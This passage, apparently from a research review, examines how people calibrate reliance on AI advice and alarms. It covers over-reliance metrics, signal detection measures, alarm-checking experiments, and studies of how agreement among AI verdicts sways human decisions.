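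The other drawback is that both measures leave out cases where the person and the advice agreed from the start. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of classifying such cases. If someone mistakes dust for smoke, gets a false alert and sticks with their first impression, the traditional classification counts this as over-reliance, while RAIR and RSR exclude it. This is a serious omission for research on corroboration, because a false alert that confirms a person's own mistake is one of the main concerns.

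"Over-reliance" also has more than one formula. It often means the share of wrong advice that people accept, but Raees and Papangelis list a version that divides by all initial disagreements:

over-reliance = right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice ÷ all decisions with initial disagreement

Suppose a person disagrees with the AI 100 times, the AI is wrong in 20 of those cases, and the person gives in every time. This formula divides the 20 cases by all 100 disagreements, so it gives an over-reliance of 20%, even though the person accepted all of the wrong advice. Studies that report "over-reliance" may therefore not be comparable if they calculate it differently.

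### Why higher accuracy does not prove better calibration

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of AI advice, 16 of which reported accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* uses accuracy as its main measure of "appropriate reliance". But accuracy can rise merely because people follow more advice.

A fourfold split of decisions makes this visible. Each outcome has its own rate:

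correct following = true alerts followed ÷ all alerts

wrong override = true alerts rejected ÷ all alerts

wrong following = false alerts followed ÷ all alerts

corrective override = false alerts rejected ÷ all alerts

Accuracy is the share of all flags that a user handles correctly, either by following a true flag (correct following) or by rejecting a false one (corrective override). Suppose that 75% of a monitor's flags are true. At baseline, a user follows 70% of the true flags and rejects 40% of the false ones. Display A raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 30%, while display B raises them to 72% and 54%.

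| Out of 1,000 flags | Baseline | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct following | 525 | 600 | 540 |
| Wrong override | 225 | 150 | 210 |
| Wrong following | 150 | 175 | 115 |
| Corrective override | 100 | 75 | 135 |
| Right decisions | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.39 | −0.68 | −0.24 |

Both displays raise accuracy by five percentage points, but only display B helps the user tell true flags from false ones. With display A, the user's rate of following flags rises by ten percentage points for true and false flags alike. With display B, the user's response to true flags is largely unchanged, but they reject many more false ones.

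The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues apply to AI advice. Here the thing to detect is whether the flag is true:

d′ = z(share of true flags followed) − z(share of false flags followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of true flags followed) + z(share of false flags followed)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when a person follows true and false flags equally often, and it grows as the person gets better at telling the two apart. Response bias, c, is negative when a person tends to accept flags and positive when they tend to reject them. Display A mostly changes c, and display B mostly changes d′. Both formulas assume that impressions of true and false flags vary equally around their averages, and both need a correction when someone follows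 all or none of the true flags, or all or none of the false ones.

The gain from display A depends entirely on the PPV:

accuracy = PPV × share of true flags followed + (1 − PPV) × share of false flags rejected

If a person follows x percentage points more of both the true and the false flags, accuracy changes by x × (2 × PPV − 1), which is a gain whenever the PPV is above 50%. Someone who followed every flag in the example would be right 75% of the time, more often than people using either display, without judging any of the flags. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Schoeffer and colleagues (2025) formalised this as the blind-adherence paradox. In that experiment, people were more accurate with the fullest display than with the simplest (66.9% compared with 61.8%), but they rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%).

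The paradox reverses when PPV is low. The monitor in the first section had a PPV of about 15%. If users followed and rejected its flags at the rates in the example, their accuracy would be 44.5% at baseline, 37.5% with display A and 56.7% with display B. A display that looked helpful in a laboratory where most flags were true could therefore do harm in a control room where most are false.

Better discrimination doesn't always mean a better outcome, though. The two displays lead to the same number of mistakes, 325 in 1,000, but A leads to fewer wrong overrides. If rejecting a true flag does more harm than following a false one, as it might well with wildfires, users would do better with display A. Researchers need to report all four outcomes so that readers can judge for themselves how much harm each kind of mistake does.

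The four outcomes still need careful interpretation, because their frequencies depend on how often the advice is right. Participants in the used-car experiment did slightly better than chance when they overrode the AI, even though they did so wrongly more than twice as often as rightly (20.8% of all trials compared with 9.7%). The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so someone who overrode it at random would have made three wrong overrides for every right one.

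*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. It divides the shortfall in people's results into a loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and a loss from failing to tell when to rely on it and when not to. It can also account for the consequences of each decision, because it measures payoffs rather than counting right answers.

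### Are trust and reliance one thing or two?

Researchers have mixed up trust and behaviour for decades. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "trust calibration" to an early study that defined it as the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable the system is, which makes trust a kind of behaviour. But the review also describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved the calibration of people's confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review found that the field still had no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

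Papers from 2026 still differ on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis want researchers to measure trust, reliance and appropriate reliance separately. They say agreement and switching rates measure only reliance, while RAIR and RSR measure whether it is appropriate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* starts from the common view that reliance is a consequence of trust, and it measures reliance with a questionnaire.

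*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers distinguish trust from reliance but measure both in much the same way, for example by counting how often people follow advice. Its larger objection is that calibration makes sense only if someone knows the right answer, the standard of trustworthiness is stable, and the decision is well defined. More rigorous formulas have the same limit because they depend on the same assumptions.

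There is a fairly strong case for measuring trust ratings and responses to alerts separately, since the two differed in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. The larger objection matters more when people disagree about what counts as a problem, or never learn whether an alert was true, than it does for a smoke alert, where a crew can usually find out whether there was a fire.

### Tracking the gap during use

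Most studies measure trust and reliance at fixed points or average them over a session. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tracks the gap between trust and trustworthiness as a person uses it. At each step t, it calculates

gap = human trust estimate − machine trustworthiness estimate

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counts as over-trust, and an equally large negative gap counts as under-trust. Either triggers a warning, sometimes with an extra instruction to the chatbot to correct or explain its answer.

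Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. Whether they accepted each answer made up about 85% of the human estimate, and their ratings made up the rest. A hidden observer added flaws to some answers and scored events that should raise or lower the machine estimate. The study was about AI advice, but a monitor that tracked its users' trust in alerts would face many of the same problems.

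Every session opened in "under-trust" before the person had seen any answers, because the machine estimate began at 0.925 and the human estimates began between 0.54 and 0.75. The 0.925 was the language model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. The initial questionnaire also contained a scoring error that made people who worried more about privacy appear more trusting.

Timing also produced false readings. The machine estimate fell as soon as the observer recorded a flaw, but the human estimate couldn't change until the person had read and rated the answer. The measure could therefore show over-trust for one step even if the person spotted the flaw immediately.

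The thresholds didn't work as intended either. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for legal tasks, where they judged the risk to be highest, but legal tasks triggered the fewest interventions because the gaps there were smaller. Overall, 103 of the 144 steps crossed their threshold, and people could start to ignore a system that reports miscalibration so often.

A smaller gap between the human and machine estimates didn't necessarily mean that people had become better calibrated. In all six cases where the system detected over-trust and the chatbot corrected its answer, the gap narrowed because the correction raised the machine estimate. The human estimate also rose in three of those cases. Since the observer both chose when to intervene and scored the results, the study can't show whether corrections improve calibration.

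Ding and colleagues conclude that a system needs to keep the evidence behind each estimate to identify which side caused a gap. They also recommend starting from evidence about the task, or leaving the state undefined until there is enough. For an AI monitor, the natural evidence would be the share of its recent alerts that proved true, which operators could compare with their own estimates of the PPV. Measuring that share would require following up the alerts people rejected as well as those they acted on.

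## What do people do when they can check an alert against the underlying data?

The data behind an alert are often the easiest second signal to get. In alarm experiments, a quick and accurate check largely stops people from ignoring alarms and helps them reject false ones. But people also check when it probably isn't worth the time, and they can misread the data or look for the wrong thing. Most of this evidence comes from students using simulated alarms, not from people using real AI monitors.

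*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence, from four experiments with 256 participants in total. The experiments used the same simulated chemical plant as Wiczorek and Manzey. Participants ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the result, while an alarm inspected containers of the finished product. The alarm showed a red light to indicate a faulty container and a green light to indicate a good one, and participants had five seconds to click "rework" or let the container pass.

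The alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones in all five groups. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, ranging from 5% to 81%. As that share rose, the PPV increased from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, while the NPV fell from 98% to 41%.

Participants earned 2 points for a right decision about a container and lost 2 for a wrong one, whether a miss or a false alarm. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order, and their bonus pay depended on their total. After a practice round, the researchers showed them how often the alarm was right and wrong, so ignorance of the PPV is unlikely to explain any odd behaviour afterwards.

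### When no check is possible

The 56 people in the first experiment couldn't check the containers. They are apparently the same people Wiczorek and Manzey had studied, whose average response rates at low PPVs looked like probability matching. Individually, though, 16 of the 35 people whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less ignored more than 90% of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, and three responded to practically all of them.

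Ignoring alarms was most common at a PPV of 10%, where seven of 12 people did it, compared with four of 12 at 50%. At PPVs of 70% and 90%, 16 of 21 people responded to nearly every alarm.

Earlier work had found much more matching. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all alarms or none. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) also reports this result. The split between the two strategies seems to vary a lot between experiments. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss later reviewed his own studies and found that up to 52% of people used an all-or-nothing strategy when they had no way to check the alarms.

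At PPVs below 50%, responding to only some alarms loses points for the same reason that probability matching does. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the participants who did this were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and saw a partial response as a compromise.

Ignoring nearly all alarms is an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect, but under these payoffs it was the best response to any PPV below 50%. At 50%, responding and ignoring earned the same points on the containers, but ignoring left more time for orders.

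Ignoring alarms can still be dangerous, because a miss in a real plant may do far more harm than a false alarm. When a miss would be that harmful and operators can't check the alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every one, as airline pilots usually must with collision-avoidance alerts. They also suggest automating the response when the PPV is above 50%, since people tend to follow nearly all of those alarms anyway.

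Getty and colleagues (1995), whose results Manzey and colleagues summarise, measured how quickly people responded instead. Responses were mostly quick at PPVs of 39% and above but clearly slower at 25%. In a driving study, *Alarm mistrust* (2003), people reacted better to more reliable collision alarms, although they still failed to avoid collisions after reliable ones. Bliss found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the person's main task also had modest effects on how often people responded.

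### When a quick check gives the right answer

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check an alert by opening a coloured image of the heat inside the container, which always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on orders.

When people could check the underlying data, they almost stopped ignoring alarms. None of the 32 people whose alarms had a PPV of 10% or 30% ignored more than 90% of their alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second block. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 10% to 70%. People followed most alarms without checking only when the PPV was 90%, and even then only five of the 16 participants followed nearly all of them in the second block.

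The table compares how often people made the right decision about an alarm with the highest rate they could have achieved without checking. They would achieve that rate by ignoring every alarm when the PPV is low and following every alarm when it is high.

| PPV | Alarms per 100 containers | Best possible without a check | Actual result with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 90% right | 98% right |
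| 30% | 47 | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 53 | 50% | between 87% and 95% |
| 70% | 62 | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 72 | 90% | 87% |

People made their best decisions with the least trustworthy alarms, because those were the alarms they checked. At a PPV of 90%, they did slightly worse than if they had followed every alarm, possibly because an alarm counted as ignored if nobody responded within five seconds, and the 90% group had the most alarms to deal with.

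These results are strong evidence that a second signal can help people tell true alarms from false ones. At a PPV of 30%, following more alarms would have made people less accurate, so the improvement to 95% must have come from better judgments about which alarms were true. The image was a perfect check, though, so people who looked at it could be certain whether an alarm was true.

Other experiments had similar results. In Bliss, Jeans and Prioux's *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity* (1996), 100 students kept a moving target on course while responding to alarms. Students who received information about whether each alarm was valid responded less often but more appropriately. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment by Bustamante in which validity information helped people tell true alarms from false ones when only 18% of alarms were true. In Bliss's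 review of his own studies, at most 12% of people used an all-or-nothing strategy when they had validity information.

### Slower checks and busier people

People checked somewhat less often overall when checking took more effort, but the pattern barely changed. In the third experiment, 60 participants had to inspect both temperature and pressure to be sure about a container, which took about 14 seconds. Checking was still the most common response at PPVs from 10% to 70%, and only three participants ignored more than 80% of alarms.

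Adding to people's workload changed their responses more. The fourth experiment used the eight-second check again but gave 60 new participants a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order to replace coolant. People now followed most alarms without checking at a PPV of 70% as well as at 90%, and they ignored most alarms at 10%. Three of the 12 people in the 10% group ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Checking was the main response only at PPVs of 30% and 50%.

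The cry-wolf effect can therefore return even when a perfect check is available, if people are busy enough. Manzey and colleagues note that Bliss and Dunn (2000) also found a stronger cry-wolf effect under a heavy workload. Adding a checking tool to a control room may help little if staff don't have time to use it.

Workload also affected how often people checked green lights. In the second experiment, they hardly ever did so when the NPV was 98%, but they checked about 40% of them when it was 93%. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% at an NPV of 93%.

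Checking whether an alarm is right to be silent can take a lot of attention, because people have to watch the data even when nothing has happened. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, studied this with 65 students in a simulated cockpit. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults and gave no false alarms, and a fifth group had no alarm. All four alarms helped students detect faults. But students whose alarm caught only 69% had to give monitoring more attention, and their relative performance on another task declined.

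Onnasch and colleagues also describe an analysis by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which combined 22 studies of imperfect automation. When the automation was less than about 70% reliable (with an uncertainty range of 65% to 75%), people did worse with it than without it. This threshold is not a minimum PPV, because reliability here covers misses as well as false alarms. In the plant experiments, people whose alerts had a PPV of 10% made excellent decisions because they could check the underlying data.

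### Did people check too much?

Manzey and colleagues describe the frequent checks at low PPVs as "over-checking" because most only confirmed that the alarm was false. Whether checking so often was a mistake depends on how the benefits of a check compare with its drawbacks, and both can be estimated from the paper's figures.

In the first experiment, people whose alerts had a PPV of 50% or less completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, or roughly one every 10 seconds. At 1.5 points an order, they would lose about 1.15 points by spending eight seconds on a check.

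The gain depends on how often a person would have been wrong without the check. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring an alarm is right nine times out of ten, so it earns 1.6 points on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2). A perfect check always leads to a right decision, which earns 2 points, so it gains 0.4. In general:

gain from a perfect check = 4 × PPV or 4 × (1 − PPV), whichever is smaller

The table also shows the gain from a less reliable check that would correctly identify 90% of true alarms and 90% of false ones.

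| PPV | Gain from a perfect check | Gain from a check that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0 |

If each check deducts 1.15 points, a perfect check is clearly worthwhile at a PPV of 50%, about breaks even at 30% and 70%, and loses points at 10% and 90%. At a PPV of 10%, a participant who checked all 42 alarms in a block would lose about 31 points overall, roughly a third of the 90 or so points that participants earned per block from orders.

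Each check may have lost people fewer points than this. At PPVs of 50% and below, people completed about 14 fewer orders per block in the second experiment than in the first, which lost them 21 points. These groups saw an average of about 47 alarms per block. If they checked 40 of them, they lost about 0.5 points per check, or less if we also count their checks of green lights. Some checks may have filled time that people would otherwise have spent waiting for the next order. At a loss of 0.5 points per check, checking at a PPV of 10% nearly breaks even.

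Neither estimate is precise, since the second compares different people in different experiments. The longer check raises the same doubt about the time-based estimate. By that estimate, spending 14 seconds on a check should have lost people about 2 points, enough that checking would not have been worthwhile at any PPV except 50%. Yet people in the third experiment completed 59 orders on average, about the same as in the first block of the second experiment.

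The green lights are better evidence of over-checking. At an NPV of 93%, a perfect check gains only 0.28 points on average (4 × 0.07), which is less than either estimate of the points lost by checking. People still checked about 40% of these lights.

People also checked far more at a PPV of 10% than at 90%, although the gain in points per check is the same. Lack of time may explain part of the difference. At a PPV of 90%, there were 72 alarms per 100 containers, and checking every alarm would have taken nearly ten minutes of a 13-minute block.

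All these calculations assume that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If ignoring a true alarm had lost 20 points instead of 2, a perfect check at a PPV of 10% would have gained 2.2 points, which is well worth the time. Checking that looks excessive in this experiment could therefore be sensible for a fire dispatcher.

An imperfect check can be much less useful. At a PPV of 10%, a check that is right 90% of the time and confirms the alarm raises the probability of a real problem to only 50%. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, such a check can't improve the decision. People who have learned to rely on a nearly perfect check could easily give a weaker one too much weight, but these experiments didn't test that. Manzey and colleagues say it is still unknown how much doubt a check must remove to have the effects they observed.

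Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that ignoring alarms harms safety and checking all of them harms productivity, which is one argument for graded alarms.

### Why people check alarms they expect to be false

People may feel that a miss is worse than a false alarm, regardless of the points at stake. Participants in the plant experiments played chemical plant operators, who in real life would have good reason to fear a miss. People may also find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a machine than one made by ignoring it. Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe the same pattern, in which people accept a little uncertainty when they follow an alarm but not when they contradict it. According to Manzey and colleagues, the first results of that research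 favour the second explanation.

There is also evidence for the first. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), showed 72 students blurred grids of digits for one second each, along with a cue about whether the grid contained a 3. Students could give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so the second look was worth taking only if it cut the chance of a mistake by more than ten percentage points. The second look could still leave students with the wrong answer, unlike the check in the plant experiments.

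Wiczorek and Meyer told some students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. The points were the same for both groups, but the "cancer screeners" rechecked more often. The difference came mainly from students whose cues were prone to false alarms. Students also rechecked more often after a "no target" cue than after a "target" cue, even when both were right 80% of the time. Both results fit a fear of misses. However, the tissue-sorting students also rechecked "no target" cues more often when the two cues were equally accurate. The researchers think this may be because those students' task was still to look for a 3.

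False alarms may also make people doubt a monitor's silence. In this experiment, students who thought they were screening for cancer often rechecked both kinds of cue when the cues were prone to false alarms. There was no such effect in the first plant experiment, where everyone relied on the green light almost completely when the NPV was 86% or higher, even if most red lights were false. The effect, which earlier experiments also found, may therefore depend on the task and on how serious a miss seems.

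### When people do worse than the alarm alone

How much a check helps depends on how well the person interprets the data. In many tasks the data are always on the screen, and people have to combine what they see with what the alarm indicates. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) cites several studies in which people and an alarm together did worse than the alarm would have done alone.

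In their own experiment, 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones by judging the length of bars in a picture. Half the products were faulty. Students first worked alone and then with an automated aid that recommended "sort out" or "pass". One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Only some students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

The table converts the reported sensitivities (d′) into approximate percentages of correct answers, assuming that misses and false alarms were equally common. The last row shows the best possible result under Bayes' theorem if the aid's errors were unrelated to the students' own.

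| | With the weaker aid | With the better aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 70% | 90% |
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Students with the aid, no feedback | 79% | 84% |
| Students with the aid and feedback | 79% | 89% |
| Ideal combination | 84% | 92% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid lost most of its advantage. They would have been right more often if they had followed every recommendation without looking at the picture. Feedback closed most of this gap, but operators who reject an alert may never find out whether it was true.

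Students with the weaker aid had the opposite problem and did worse with it than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) conclude that they should have ignored it. But if the aid's errors were unrelated to their own, the students could have gained a little by following it only when the picture left them unsure. In that case, they would have been wrong to give the aid so much weight, but not to use it.

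The evidence that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves was mixed at best. Students rated their confidence in their own decisions about as highly as their trust in the better aid (3.5 and 3.4 out of 5), although the aid was clearly more accurate. But confident students didn't use the aids any less than others did. Students who trusted their aid more after training relied more on its "pass" cues (a correlation of 0.31), but they didn't follow its "sort out" cues more.

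Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate and feel that they should contribute something even when the aid is better, and give its advice some weight even when it is worse. This would explain both kinds of mistake, but the experiment didn't test it.

People sometimes do better than the alarm alone. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students look for weapons and other banned items in X-ray images of bags, with up to nine seconds per image. When the system gave them a simple "danger" or "safe" message, they did better than the system alone, whether it was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The improvement in sensitivity was about 70% with the least reliable system and 11% with the most reliable. But there were only six people at each level, and Zhou had excluded one participant for being less accurate than the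 system, which biases the comparison in people's favour.

### When people check the wrong thing

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested more than 110 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in realistic X-ray images of cabin bags. A simulated detection system put a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. The screeners had 15 seconds to examine each image and decide whether the bag was safe.

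The system framed 48 of the 64 bombs and also produced 32 false alerts, giving a PPV of 60%. For one group of screeners, all the false alerts were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame. For the third group, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

The screeners judged the frames well, accepting far more of the correct ones than of the false ones. Working with the system, they found 90–93% of the bombs, while the system alone found 75%.

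Screeners missed more knives when some of the frames were misplaced, with a difference of about eight percentage points between groups. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. Screeners' trust ratings were about the same in all three groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the danger.

In these cases, the alert was wrong about the explosive, but the bag still needed searching. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may stop looking once they have dealt with the frame, although the researchers didn't track eye movements to confirm this. Someone checking a camera image could similarly decide that the marked plume is dust and miss smoke on the next ridge.

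The researchers recommend sending every flagged bag for a second search instead of letting screeners clear the alert on screen. They also want screeners to keep checking the images for other threats, because people found most of the bombs that the system missed. Misplaced frames could have a larger effect at a real airport, where only 2–4% of bags contain a banned item, even counting the test items that security staff add, compared with about 24% in the experiment.

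## Do people over-trust a flag when AI signals agree?

Four recent studies of car buyers, crowd workers and trivia experts found that people follow AI advice more often when the signals behind it agree than when they conflict. This is over-trust only if people give the agreement more weight than it deserves, and only one of the studies fixed in advance how much weight it deserved. None of the studies tested an AI monitor.

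### When agreement carries no information

The clearest evidence of over-trust comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car experiment. It involved 240 people, nearly all living in Germany, who had bought or assessed used cars, but not professionally. They judged whether sellers' asking prices were reasonable or too high, and three car experts supplied the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed each car in three separate runs, once from the photographs, once from the written specifications and once from both. The assessment based on both served as the advice to participants.

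Each participant judged 16 cars. A quarter of the participants saw only the advice, and a quarter saw the advice with a short explanation. Another quarter saw the advice with the two separate verdicts, and the rest saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each.

The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photo and specification verdicts agreed. If "overpriced" is treated as the flag, its PPV was also 75% in both cases. Agreement was therefore no reason to follow the advice more often, but participants did so anyway:

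| Photo and specification verdicts | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.23 |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% | 66.3% | 0.17 |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 63.2% | 0.39 |
| Disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 0.42 |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed right advice more often and overrode wrong advice less often. They made slightly more correct decisions, but only because the advice was usually right. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, did not improve. Seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect.

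Corrective overrides fell from 90 in 240 chances to 60 in 240, but the size of this drop is uncertain because each person saw only two cars for which the verdicts agreed and the advice was wrong, and only eight different cars were involved. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger. Showing the verdicts raised how often people followed the advice by more when the verdicts agreed than when they disagreed, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 experiments. The researchers found no sign that this pattern depended on whether the advice was right.

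Only one of the researchers' four preregistered predictions held up. They expected the separate verdicts to improve decisions, but the overall gain of 2.2 percentage points could have been chance (p = 0.074). They expected the most benefit when the verdicts disagreed, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. They also expected the verdicts to help more when explanations came with them, but found no clear evidence of that.

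The results supported only the prediction that explanations would improve decisions. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but they too seem to have worked by making people follow more advice. People with explanations followed 74.6% of correct advice, compared with 69.9% for people without them, and both groups rejected about the same amount of wrong advice.

The experiment could have missed small benefits. It had an 80% chance of detecting an overall gain of 3.7 percentage points from the separate verdicts, and comparisons between two individual displays needed a gain of about 5.9 points for the same chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement from showing disagreement than against a small one.

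Following agreed advice more often was a reasonable guess for people who knew nothing else about the system. Nobody told them that agreement was uninformative, and they never learned whether their decisions were right. In other systems, agreement is often good evidence. If the photo and specification verdicts had been independent and each right 70% of the time, a verdict they agreed on would have been right 84% of the time, by the formula that Sasahara and colleagues use. The experiment shows that people will act on agreement without evidence that it means anything, but not that they would continue after seeing evidence that it means nothing.

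Several things could explain why disagreement had no effect. The display had no explanation of what a conflict meant, and the photo verdict tended to be "reasonable", so people may not have thought it important when that verdict disagreed. People also rejected wrong advice more often on the cars where the verdicts disagreed, even when they couldn't see the verdicts (46.2%, compared with 37.5%). Those mistakes may have been easier to spot from the listing, but eight cars of each kind are too few to be sure.

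### When a panel of AIs is unanimous

In a second experiment, agreement was informative. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site for *More Isn't Always Better*. Each person predicted one of three things: whether someone in a 1990s US census earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again.

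Each participant judged 50 cases. For each case, they gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were small prediction models called decision trees, and a language model wrote an explanation for each verdict. Each tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so the AIs' individual accuracy was the same for every panel size.

Three AIs helped more than one did on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy did not clearly change on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

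Whether the panel was unanimous had a much larger effect on people's answers. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel. The two middle columns are RAIR and RSR from earlier, which add up to about 1 when people can't tell right advice from wrong.

| Task and panel | Switched to a right majority (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority (RSR) | Total |
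|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 21% | 1.11 |
| Income, split | 46% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 42% | 0.96 |
| Reoffending, split | 31% | 75% | 1.06 |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 32% | 0.91 |
| Dating, split | 37% | 65% | 1.02 |

On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time when the panel was split but only 21% of the time when it was unanimous. The totals stay near 1 throughout, so unanimity mostly made people switch more often and had little effect on how well they could tell when to switch. The results of the used-car experiment were similar.

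Here, by contrast, some of the extra switching was warranted. Tsuchiya and Baba report that panels were more accurate when they were unanimous. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a unanimous panel of three would have been right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70%. The real gap was probably smaller, because all the trees learned from the same 500 cases. Still, people's accuracy rose after they saw unanimous advice on the reoffending and dating tasks.

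The income task is a better candidate for over-trust, because accuracy there did not rise after unanimous advice. The published averages suggest why. Suppose that a unanimous panel was right in a share r of the cases where it contradicted the person. People's final answers in those cases were right 57% of the time, so:

0.90 × r + 0.21 × (1 − r) = 0.57

This gives an r of about 0.52, a rough estimate because it combines averages across people. Unanimous panels were usually right about income, but mostly in cases where people already agreed with them. When a unanimous panel contradicted someone, it was right only about half the time, yet people switched 84% of the time. Participants had no easy way to discover that unanimous panels were so unreliable in these cases.

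Tsuchiya and Baba used cases where the AIs happened to agree instead of assigning unanimity at random, so those cases may have differed from the others in ways that also affected people's answers. The used-car experiment's comparison of agreement with disagreement had the same weakness, but its design also allowed a comparison between people who saw the agreement and people who didn't.

### How much one dissenting AI matters

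People should trust a split panel less than a unanimous one. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Lower trust after a narrow vote can therefore be well calibrated.

In their model, only the margin of the vote matters. A four-to-one vote counts as much as a three-to-nothing vote, and a three-to-two vote counts no more than a single AI's opinion. The next table compares this standard with how often Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

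| Vote | Majority right, if errors are independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

On all three tasks, people switched less often when more dissent was visible, even when the margin was the same. One dissenter in a panel of five seems to have discouraged switching more than it should under the model. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between separate groups of about 30 people and the AIs' errors were not really independent.

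People's final answers became more accurate on every task after they saw two-to-one and four-to-one votes, but not after three-to-two votes. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people, which could be one reason five AIs were no better than one. Another possible reason is that a three-to-two vote provides little evidence.

Agreement also changed how sure people felt. On a scale from 0 to 6, a unanimous panel of three raised average confidence by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and a two-to-one vote lowered it by about 0.2. Unanimous advice raised confidence even on the income task, where accuracy did not improve.

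In a follow-up with 88 of the participants, the three AIs had human faces, names and a conversational style. This had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people switched.

### When an AI confirms a person's own mistake

An AI can also agree with the person. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On one type of question, each team chose an answer together, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, so they used the AIs well overall.

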